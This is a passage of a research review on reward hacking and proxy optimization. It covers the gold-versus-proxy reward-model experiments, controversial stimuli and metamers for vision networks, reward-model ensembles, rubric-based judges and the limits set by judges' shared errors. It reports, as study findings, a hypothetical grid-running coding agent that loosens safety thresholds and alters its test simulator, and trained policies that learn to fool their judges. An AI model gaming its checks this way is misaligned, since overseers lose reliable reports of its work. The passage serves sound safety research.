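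To test the prediction, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses on each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average reward that the large model gave at any n. Four possible growth curves fitted the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy as follows.

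| Growth of the peak reward with M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The returns clearly diminish, but these results barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. When the labels contained no noise, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit for the two larger proxies. With enough noise to change about a third of the labels, the curve still fitted well, with R² around 0.95.

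The fits support the shape of the formula more than the height of the ceiling, because each curve has two adjustable constants. The judge was also a neural network, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the models agree with people.

More fundamentally, the model's independence assumption can't be literally true of the experiment. If rewards were independent, a proxy could learn nothing from comparisons about a response that wasn't in them. But all the test prompts were new, and the proxies still chose better responses than chance would, so they must have learned something general about what makes a response good. The paper treats p as a rough stand-in for this generalization.

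### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a much more capable agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest average score on a fixed proxy, which rates only outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an energy grid, and the proxy is based on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests.

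People can correct any particular mistake of this kind once they know about it. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information the proxy would need in order to rule out all of them in advance. In simplified notation, their Theorem 1 gives the minimum as

I(r*; r̂) ≥ d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2) / p.

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, or how many bits the proxy carries about what people want. V† is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward that the agent would achieve with the best proxy anyone could choose without knowing what people want. The function d is the two-group KL divergence used in the limit on disagreements, with V† in place of P and V̄ + σ̄/2 in place of ε. It is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

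Each outcome has a highest probability with which the agent could produce it, averaged over the environments it might face. The remaining symbol, p, is the largest of these averages.

Dividing by p has a large effect because the proxy's highest-scoring attainable outcome has to be safe. If any given outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the proxy needs about a million high-scoring safe outcomes for us to expect one of them to be attainable.

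For example, suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then d is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, so a proxy built from comparisons alone would need at least 4 million of them. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, and language models learn from far more human text than that, although much of it reveals little about what people want.

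Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For their coding agent, an outcome is a record of all future prompts, data and logs. Specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes, and doing so for millions or billions of contingencies would be hopeless. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, and the theorem's practical importance depends on them.

In the situations they consider, an agent that acts at random is safe because it is too incompetent to do much damage. Their safety threshold therefore lies between the value of optimizing an arbitrary goal and the value of the best policy chosen in ignorance. A related paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), uses different reference points. The upper one is the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent, and the lower one is the value of a simple course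 of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the upper point, while a catastrophe undoes much of what people have built.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. However few bits people can communicate, some proxy of at most that many bits, combined with some positive amount of optimization pressure, lets the agent do better on average than those policies. The only condition is that some of those policies might turn out better than others.

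This proves that a safe and useful amount of optimization exists. The proof doesn't specify that amount, guarantee a large gain, or cover every proxy developers might already have.

### Whether outcomes are independent

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. For example, if the owner is pleased to find the diamond in the vault at 9:00, the agent can't infer that the owner would also like it to be there at 9:01.

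The evidence for convergence counts against this assumption. Separately trained networks substantially agree about which things are alike, and people presumably value similar outcomes similarly. A learner that shares these categories can apply one human judgment to many cases. If the things people care about are also natural latents, a few variables might determine most of an outcome's value.

Marklund and colleagues recognize the problem and offer another version of the theorem. They divide the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The agent knows the cells in advance, so it can generalize perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The formula is the same except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell, which can be much higher than the chance of reaching a particular outcome.

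They doubt that this helps much. They argue that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable in a deterministic environment. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, then reaching the cell is no easier than reaching any one of them, and the minimum number of bits doesn't change.

That argument depends on an extreme assumption about what a cell contains. Suppose each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million, and a cell holds a thousand outcomes. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the proxy in the earlier example still needs 4 million bits. If they are attainable independently of each other, the minimum falls to about 4,000 bits, or about 6 bits if the cell holds a million outcomes. A broad concept such as "the diamond is in the vault" covers a huge variety of situations, and in most environments at least one of them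 will be attainable. Generalization could remove most of the burden for such concepts.

The timing of human feedback also matters. The theorems assume that people finalize the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, so the proxy has to cover many contingencies. If people can keep correcting it afterwards, they can focus on the outcomes the agent can actually reach. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising way to reduce the risk without limiting the agent's abilities.

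The version with cells also makes the unrealistic assumption that the agent knows the exact boundaries between them. Networks agree much better about broad categories than about fine distinctions, so an agent could easily learn a cell for "diamonds in the vault" that also contains excellent fakes. People would then need far fewer bits to describe what they want, but each approving judgment about a real diamond would also raise the score of the fakes. How much optimization the concept could bear would again depend on how common such fakes are among the plans the agent considers and how highly they score.

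## Inputs optimized to separate similar networks

Very different neural networks often predict people's judgments of ordinary images about equally well. To find out which network works most like a person, researchers who use networks as models of human vision need images on which the networks disagree, and some now create those images by optimization. Their experiments are the most direct tests so far of whether similarity between networks survives a search for exceptions.

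### Faces that divide six networks

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks. Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces. Another two learned to compress and reconstruct faces, again one from each kind of image. The fifth learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the settings, such as shape, texture and lighting, that a graphics program used to generate a face. The sixth learned to classify photographs of objects and had no special training on faces.

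The 864 participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs on a screen from "same person" to most dissimilar. Each network ordered the same pairs by the distance between its representations of the two faces. Its score was the rank correlation between its ordering and the participant's. Some participants judged random pairs, while others judged "controversial" pairs, which the researchers had optimized so that the networks would order them differently.

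To make the controversial pairs, Guo and colleagues treated each network in turn as if it were the source of the human answers. They had trained several copies of every network from different random starting points. One copy supplied the answers, and the search compared how well a second copy predicted them (a correlation c) with how well the best of the other five networks did (a correlation r). It then adjusted the faces to raise the average of

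−e^(−10(c − r)).

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.90, this comes to −0.61. Lowering r to 0.30 brings it almost to zero. Lowering r further gains little, so the search concentrates on the networks that its pictures don't yet separate. Guo and colleagues also kept the search close to pictures that looked like faces, and threw out sets with visible flaws.

They repeated the experiment with three kinds of face.

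| Faces | Random pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, seen from the front | No significant differences | Identification and reconstruction networks trained on generated faces did worse than the other four |
| Generated, turned to different angles | Inverse rendering, identification (generated faces) and reconstruction (photographs) did best | Inverse rendering and reconstruction (photographs) beat the other four |
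| Photorealistic | Identification (photographs) beat the other five | Identification (photographs) and object classification beat the other four |

With frontal faces, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted people's judgments of random pairs, but some clearly differed on controversial pairs. On controversial pairs, the networks also fell further below the noise ceiling, the best score any model could get given that people disagree with each other. With turned faces, inverse rendering's lead over the weaker reconstruction network more than quadrupled on the study's transformed correlation scale.

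With the photorealistic faces, random pairs were enough to separate the networks. Some of the agreement on frontal faces therefore came from testing on a narrow set of pictures, and more varied ordinary inputs can reveal some of the differences an optimizer would find. Within each kind of face, the networks that did better on random pairs mostly did better on the optimized, controversial pairs too, but the best network differed between kinds of face.

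The six networks differed in task and mostly in training data, so the study doesn't show that networks trained for the same purpose on the same data would disagree on optimized faces. The search also favored faces on which copies of the same network still agreed. The results are better evidence about how well the networks agree with people. All six looked like reasonable models of human judgment on random frontal faces, but two did clearly worse than the rest on the controversial pairs.

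The search also targeted disagreement directly, whereas the planner in the vault searches for high scores and finds disagreements only if they score well. This made the experiment a harsher test than the vault. It was milder in another way, since every picture had to remain a plausible face, while a plan that tampers with a camera has no similar restriction.

An earlier version of the experiment, with 90 participants, included pairs ranging from identical faces to extremely different ones. People judged these very consistently, and all six networks came close to the noise ceiling. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), who report the experiment in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, compare controversial pairs to a magnifying glass and advise against using them as an absolute measure of a network's quality. A bad score on controversial pairs proves a difference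 exists, but it doesn't measure ε, the probability of a disagreement on an ordinary input.

### Searching without knowing the right answer

The method goes back to Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, who used it on networks that recognize handwritten digits or classify small photographs. To find an image that network A sees as a 7 and network B as a 3, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score

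min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)}.

Here A(7) is the probability network A gives that the image contains a 7, and so on. For an ordinary 7 that both networks recognize, B(3) is close to zero, and so is the score. If A gives 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B gives 80% to a 3 and 10% to a 7, the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial if its score reached 0.75.

The search can run without anyone knowing what the image shows, because if two networks confidently give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong. People have to look only at the finished image to find out which. The vault's owner could likewise train two reporters, search for plans on which they disagree, and investigate only those. But the search can't reveal mistakes that both reporters make, and two human simulators would make the same mistakes.

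Golan and colleagues compared nine digit-recognition models by optimizing images to make pairs of models disagree. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, even though the classifiers confidently labeled them as different digits, such as a 7 and a 3. Training one of the classifiers on pictures of things other than digits did not make the images recognizable. When one of the pair was a generative model, people could almost always recognize a digit, and it matched the generative model's label. A generative model learns what images of each digit look like instead of learning only to tell the digits apart.

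Thirty people then rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. A generative model predicted their ratings best overall, but the standard classifiers did better on the ordinary digits alone. Similarly, in a test with small photographs, the network that best predicted ratings of ordinary photographs came fourth on the full set, behind a partly generative model and two networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes. Choosing the network that best agreed with people on ordinary images would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for optimized images. In the face study, however, random pairs were a fairly good guide, so how far ordinary tests can be trusted seems to depend on which networks are being compared and how far the search moves from ordinary inputs.

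### Images that only a network recognizes

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same color. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activity at one stage of processing a photograph, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Because each later stage depends only on the one before, the later stages matched too, as did the network's answer.

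If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should still be able to recognize what the second image shows. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort such images into 16 categories. People did well with images matched at early stages, but their accuracy fell at later stages. It was close to chance by the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments. Three of them had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, so a good match to the brain on ordinary images did not prevent this drop in accuracy.

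Networks that learned without labels gave similar results, as did two speech-recognition networks. Sounds made to match a spoken word at the speech networks' late stages were noise to human listeners, although the networks still classified them as the original word. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports extreme cases in networks that process graphs, such as sets of linked documents.

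This kind of error is dangerous for someone who wants to optimize a learned concept, because the network represents something a person would reject as if it were a real example. Suppose engineers attach a diamond alarm to a late layer of the vault's predictor. An input that produces the same activity in that layer as a real diamond will also produce the same alarm output, however carefully they trained the alarm. More labeled examples could improve the alarm, but they couldn't restore a distinction the layer has already lost.

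The networks didn't all lose the same distinctions. Whether people could recognize a network's metamers was closely tied to whether other networks could. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, rather than forced on every learner by the task or training data. This fits what Mahner and colleagues found with ordinary photographs, where the dimensions that appeared in many networks were also the ones people could interpret. But it is a problem for any hope that rests on a single network, because a network can mostly match other networks and people on photographs and still treat a photograph as equivalent to images far outside the range they would accept.

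Metamers show that such images exist, but not how often a practical search would find them. Feather and colleagues started from noise and required only that the image produce matching activity in the network, not that it look natural. When they also favored smooth images, people recognized the results more often, though still much less often than photographs. A planner that can propose only physically possible plans might likewise never reach the strangest inputs that fit its concept.

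### Training networks to resist small changes

Adversarial training is the best-studied way to make networks more human-like on optimized inputs. During training, an algorithm repeatedly searches for small changes to an image that would make the network misclassify it. The network then learns from the altered image with the correct label. Networks trained this way are called robust, and they usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

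In Feather and colleagues' experiments, people recognized the metamers of robust vision networks considerably more often than those of standard ones, but they still had trouble with metamers from the late stages of every robust network. Training with random changes of the same size did not make metamers more recognizable. Among 25 robust networks, how robust a network was did not correlate significantly with how recognizable its metamers were. In another comparison, two networks were about equally robust for different reasons, but one had much more recognizable metamers.

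Robust networks also have more in common with each other. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measured whether networks ignore the same changes to their inputs. After adversarial training, even networks with different architectures had a large proportion of these changes in common. Jones and colleagues went further that year, proposing that robust networks trained for a given task learn highly similar representations whatever their architecture. If true, this would strongly support the case from convergence, because the agreement would hold on optimized inputs as well as ordinary ones.

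Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested the proposal with more measures and more datasets in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They altered a photograph of one thing, such as a dog, until a network represented it almost the same way as a photograph of something else, such as a fish. They then showed the altered image to a second network. More robust networks agreed more often on labels for these altered images, but less often on labels for unaltered photographs. As robustness increased, the networks' representations of unaltered photographs became more similar on the largest dataset, but not consistently on two smaller ones.

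The representations became more alike while the labels became less alike. Klabunde and colleagues traced this difference to the last layer, which converts the representation into a label. When they replaced that layer in the most robust networks and trained a new one, the labels agreed more than those of either the original robust networks or the standard ones, though the networks lost some accuracy and robustness. Two systems can therefore have much the same information about a diamond and still apply the word differently. Removing some of that disagreement may take fairly little computation, since it requires retraining only one layer.

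### Maximizing a learned concept

The experiments so far searched for disagreements or for matching activity. Optimizing for a learned concept involves a simpler search, for the input that scores highest on that concept. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, did this with the outputs of an image classifier. For example, they searched for the image that most strongly activated the "cup" output, then asked people to choose its category from 12 options. People recognized the images from a robust network about as accurately as ordinary photographs, but did relatively poorly with those from a standard network.

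This result is some of the best evidence that human-like concepts can survive optimization, because the highest-scoring image for "cup" still showed a cup. The search could use only images from a generator trained on natural-looking pictures, which helped. But both networks had the same help, so the difference between them must have come from their training.

In a harder test, Tausani and colleagues searched for images that differed as much as possible from an original photograph while keeping the "cup" output nearly as active. When they measured the difference in the pixels, the search mostly changed brightness and contrast, and people could usually recognize the images from the robust network. Measuring it at a deep layer produced more abstract changes, such as a new viewpoint or several objects instead of one. People recognized the robust network's images less well when the difference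 was measured at deeper layers, but they recognized the standard network's images better, so the robust network lost much of its advantage.

One explanation is that adversarial training usually protects against small changes to pixels. A thief who swaps a diamond for a glass copy makes a large change to what is in the scene, and perhaps to the pixels too, so there is no particular reason to expect this training to help. Golan and colleagues similarly point out that a network can resist every small change to its training images and still classify images further away in a way that no person would. The type of adversarial training may also matter. When Tausani and colleagues used a network trained against changes limited at each pixel, rather than in overall size, other robust networks recognized its images just as well or better at deeper layers.

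Robust networks can also be used to find weaknesses in human perception. People generally don't notice the small image changes that fool standard networks. But according to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small changes designed with robust networks can strongly alter what people see and push their judgments toward a chosen category. The paper calls these changes wormholes because they lead from an ordinary image to a nearby one that people place in a very different category.

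The wormholes are strong evidence of agreement between networks and people, since a network has to share a good deal with human vision to predict which of the many possible small changes to an image will affect a person. But agreement about images isn't enough for the vault, because the same altered camera image could fool both a robust network and a person.

### Images designed for neurons

Researchers have also used networks to design images for individual neurons in animals' brains. They fit a formula that predicts a neuron's activity from a network's, search for an image that should produce the response they want, and show it to the animal. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024), such images have induced the desired responses in single neurons and in small groups of them. Some of the similarity between networks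 and brains is therefore strong enough to guide a search, which a high score on ordinary photographs could not establish.

The predictions still get much worse on optimized images. Ren and Bashivan used recordings from area V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in three macaques. The animals had seen pictures of objects against natural backgrounds, as well as abstract patterns generated by an optimization procedure. Ren and Bashivan fitted their formulas to the object pictures and tested them on both kinds of image. The table shows how well a typical network predicted activity at the recording sites, each roughly one neuron.

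| Correlation between predicted and actual activity | Natural-looking pictures | Optimized patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% of sites | 38% of sites |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15% | 22% |
| Below 0.4 | 0% | 40% |

When Ren and Bashivan fitted the formula to the optimized patterns instead, it predicted responses to other such patterns better, but almost none of this improvement carried over to the natural-looking pictures. The network's activity could therefore account for the neurons fairly well in either setting, but only with a formula fitted to that setting. A reporter trained only on plans that people can follow could fail in the same way on plans they can't.

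The researchers also compared the networks on the usual harder tests, which use sketches, paintings, blurred pictures and photographs chosen for their difficulty. None of these scores significantly predicted how well a network would account for neurons' responses to the optimized patterns. Robust networks often did better than standard ones, but, as with metamers, more robustness wasn't always better. Networks trained against changes of intermediate size made the best predictions.

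### Combining networks

If many of a network's errors are not shared by other networks, it should be harder to find an input that fools several networks at once. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) optimized metamers against groups of three or four networks. They adjusted each image for ten steps to match one network's activity, then for ten steps to match the next network's, and kept rotating through the group for 40,000 steps in total.

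Images from groups of convolutional networks remained recognizable even when matched at a late stage, whereas those from a single network soon degenerated. Groups of robust convolutional networks produced especially clear images that resembled the original photographs, although the procedure did not require this. The main test of recognizability was whether around 25 other networks labeled an image correctly, so it is better evidence about agreement between models than about agreement with people, though Feather and colleagues' results suggest that the two go together.

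The gain depended on which networks were in the group. Groups of standard transformers, a newer design that compares all parts of an image with each other, produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognizable at late stages. Robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to label correctly. Adding networks therefore doesn't guarantee that what they share is the human concept. Combining several models also improved Ren and Bashivan's predictions of neurons' responses, apparently because models with almost identical overall scores often made quite different predictions for particular images.

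The multi-resolution classifier that Kulveit mentions, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, forms a group within a single network by also combining judgments from several of its layers. At first it seemed to resist small adversarial changes well. When Jie Zhang and colleagues evaluated it in 2024, they found that its design had mainly made attacks harder to compute, and that attacks adapted to it overcame most of the apparent robustness. An optimizer can therefore fail to find a disagreement that a better-suited one would find, so controversial images may also exist for the pairs of digits where Golan and colleagues' search found none.

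The more errors a second network shares with the first, the less protection it adds. Suppose each of two networks wrongly accepts one ordinary plan in a thousand, and the vault's owner allows only plans that both accept. In the worst case, where the fakes that pass outrank all honest plans, the chance that best-of-1,000 returns a fake is as follows.

| Errors the two networks share | Fakes that pass both | Chance of a fake with best-of-1,000 |
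|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| A tenth | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Only as many as chance would produce | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Networks trained on different data or for different tasks are more likely to be near the bottom of the table. Networks that agree because they share a shortcut will be near the top, and their similarity scores on ordinary images may be just as high.

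## Reward models that agree on ordinary text: what optimization exposes and what they get wrong together

Developers routinely optimize language models for "what people prefer". Each reward model is a learned version of that concept, so researchers can get several versions by training several reward models on the same human comparisons. They can then optimize a language model against one reward model and check whether the others still give its outputs similar scores.

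### A model in place of people

Tracking the true score through a whole training run would take an enormous number of human judgments, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used the labels to train and test smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

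The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R is the gain in gold score over that model, the curves were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly further optimization undoes the improvement. With best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning the decline is slower, and R reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it still held at 60,000.

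Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. The peak for best-of-n is α²/4β, so halving β with α fixed doubles the largest possible gain. It also quadruples the KL divergence at which the decline starts. More data helped too, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer than that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score.

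A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy any sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, though the larger model gained less from optimization. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, and had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

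The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests that fresh labels would help. Suppose developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new labels before each one. If α and β stay the same, the final gold score is higher by βd log k. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, but it agrees with Marklund and colleagues' argument that people can specify what they want more easily if they can keep correcting the proxy.

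The gold model is a neural network of the same type as the proxies, and its scores differ from people's preferences. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and people. If both models score long answers too highly, for example, the gold score will keep rising as the answers get longer, even if readers like them less. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold model differs from people and that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. Their curves therefore describe how agreement between models breaks down under optimization, and could underestimate the harm to people.

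### Twenty-five versions of one preference

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human judgments and compared them. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes.

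On ordinary test data, the 25 models were about equally good. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with people's preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used one reward model to pick the best of n new summaries and scored its choice with the others.

| n | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | How often a model with different pretraining makes the same choice |
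|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 26% |

The models increasingly choose different candidates, though many of the best candidates may be about equally good. The gain measured by models with different pretraining is about 76% of the gain measured by the choosing model, and this share is almost the same at n = 4, 16 and 64. Harmless noise produces this pattern, so more selection still helps.

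Reinforcement learning did more damage. The next table shows how a much larger reward model scored a chat assistant trained against the smallest reward models, which have 220 million parameters. A weaker KL penalty allows more optimization. Each ensemble averages the scores of five reward models.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble with the same pretraining | Ensemble with different pretraining |
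|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model or ensemble hardly matters. With the weakest penalty in the table, the single model's score collapses, an ensemble whose members share the same pretraining does little better, and an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately keeps most of the gain. Varying the fine-tuning seed therefore provides much less protection than varying the pretraining seed. Most of the errors specific to one reward model seem to come from representations it learned during pretraining.

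Ensembles also helped with best-of-n. When the largest reward models chose among 64 summaries, the evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the original model 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90.0% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

However, the evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some of the tests with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also favored the ensembles, but in the reinforcement learning runs it detected more cases in which quality fell as optimization continued. An evaluator that shares training data with a reward model can therefore miss some of these declines.

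### Habits that every version rewarded

Ensembles didn't prevent errors that all their members made. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an assistant for helpfulness against an ensemble of five reward models, about half of its answers were lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so people had given the reward models no obvious reason to favor them. Optimizing against each member separately produced as many lists as the ensemble did for three of the five.

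The summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and training exaggerated these preferences. When training rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Here ensembles were little better than single models, whichever way their members differed.

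Eisenstein and colleagues identified these habits by hand, and the claim that the answers got worse is partly their judgment. But the outputs were certainly far from anything in the preference data. An ensemble signals uncertainty well for inputs near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers. Far from the preference data, all its members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

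This matters for the case from convergence because the worst-case reply is usually about concepts that come apart under optimization. In this experiment, the concepts came apart in some respects, but in others they stayed together and moved away from human preferences. A researcher who compared only the reward models would have counted their shared taste for lists as convergence that had survived optimization. **Convergence can therefore survive optimization and still be convergence on the wrong concept.**

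### Newer reward models and judges

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) still found overoptimization, with the same rise and collapse in gold score when small language models were trained against a single reward model. Fu and Xue also built a reward model from several specialized parts and merged them into one network. This model generally did better than ensembles of four reward models, but its gold score still declined after peaking. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the proxies.

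Many developers now replace the reward model with a general-purpose language model that checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions. The training judge was GPT-4o mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

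A gold judge that was too strict by a constant amount couldn't produce this pattern, because its scores would still rise with the quality of the answers. Errors that change as the answers change could produce it, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers themselves, which had become more like templates. Ignoring a random half of the rubric's criteria at each step made the rubric harder to exploit. With this change, the gold score on science fell 16 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

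In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges greatly reduced exploitation but didn't end it. Training made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of good things. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, describes an experiment in which a strong judge accurately applied a flawed rubric during training. Other judges, working without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

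The review also describes an experiment with judges that reason before giving a verdict. Policies trained on judges that didn't reason learned to exploit them, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained on reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the gold judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. If the researchers had relied on the gold score alone, they would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

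Accuracy on ordinary text also doesn't reliably predict which judge will work best for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size tested. But when the judges were used to train language models to write stories, the models trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons.

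The reversal can be large. Raychev and colleagues rated the writers by Elo score, calculated from the gold model's choices between pairs of stories. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961. The writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. That was below the 542 of a writer trained by a reasoning judge with no special training for the task.

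This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' tentative finding that reward models with the same loss on test data hold up equally well under optimization. However, Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the judges differed in more than whether they reasoned. The gold model was an immediate judge, so the immediate judges may have done well partly by sharing its errors. A smaller check with a different gold model was inconclusive.

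### Why more judges stop helping

These experiments keep running into errors that several models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much such errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the ensemble's average error ē is then

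Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The average error is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by J². The variance of the sum contains J terms of size σ², one for each judge, and J(J − 1) terms that average ρσ², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by J² gives the formula. As J grows, the first part shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρσ², so adding judges cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

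An ensemble is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent judges,

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to about 2.0. The effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much optimization can inflate scores. If the errors have light tails and each judge is right on average for a given prompt, the best-scoring of K answers has an expected score at most √(2v log K) above its true quality, where v is the variance of the average error. The table gives this limit for K = 1,000, in units of σ.

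| Judges | Effective size with ρ = 0.5 | Limit with ρ = 0.5 | Limit with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

If the judges' errors are independent, adding judges makes a search much safer, but with a correlation of 0.5, going from five judges to a hundred lowers the limit by less than a tenth. Afrin and Shihab's measurements suggest that 0.5 is realistic. The four real reward models they measured had an effective size of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four share.

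An ensemble can still help. In a test on math problems, an ensemble of five judges choosing among 32 answers picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and its scores were much less inflated. More complex ways of combining the scores didn't reliably improve on a plain average.

### An error the scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab prove that a group of judges' scores alone are not enough to work out how much error the judges share. If each answer's true quality were higher by some amount h, and every judge's error on that answer were lower by h, the scores would be the same. This is true for any h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero.

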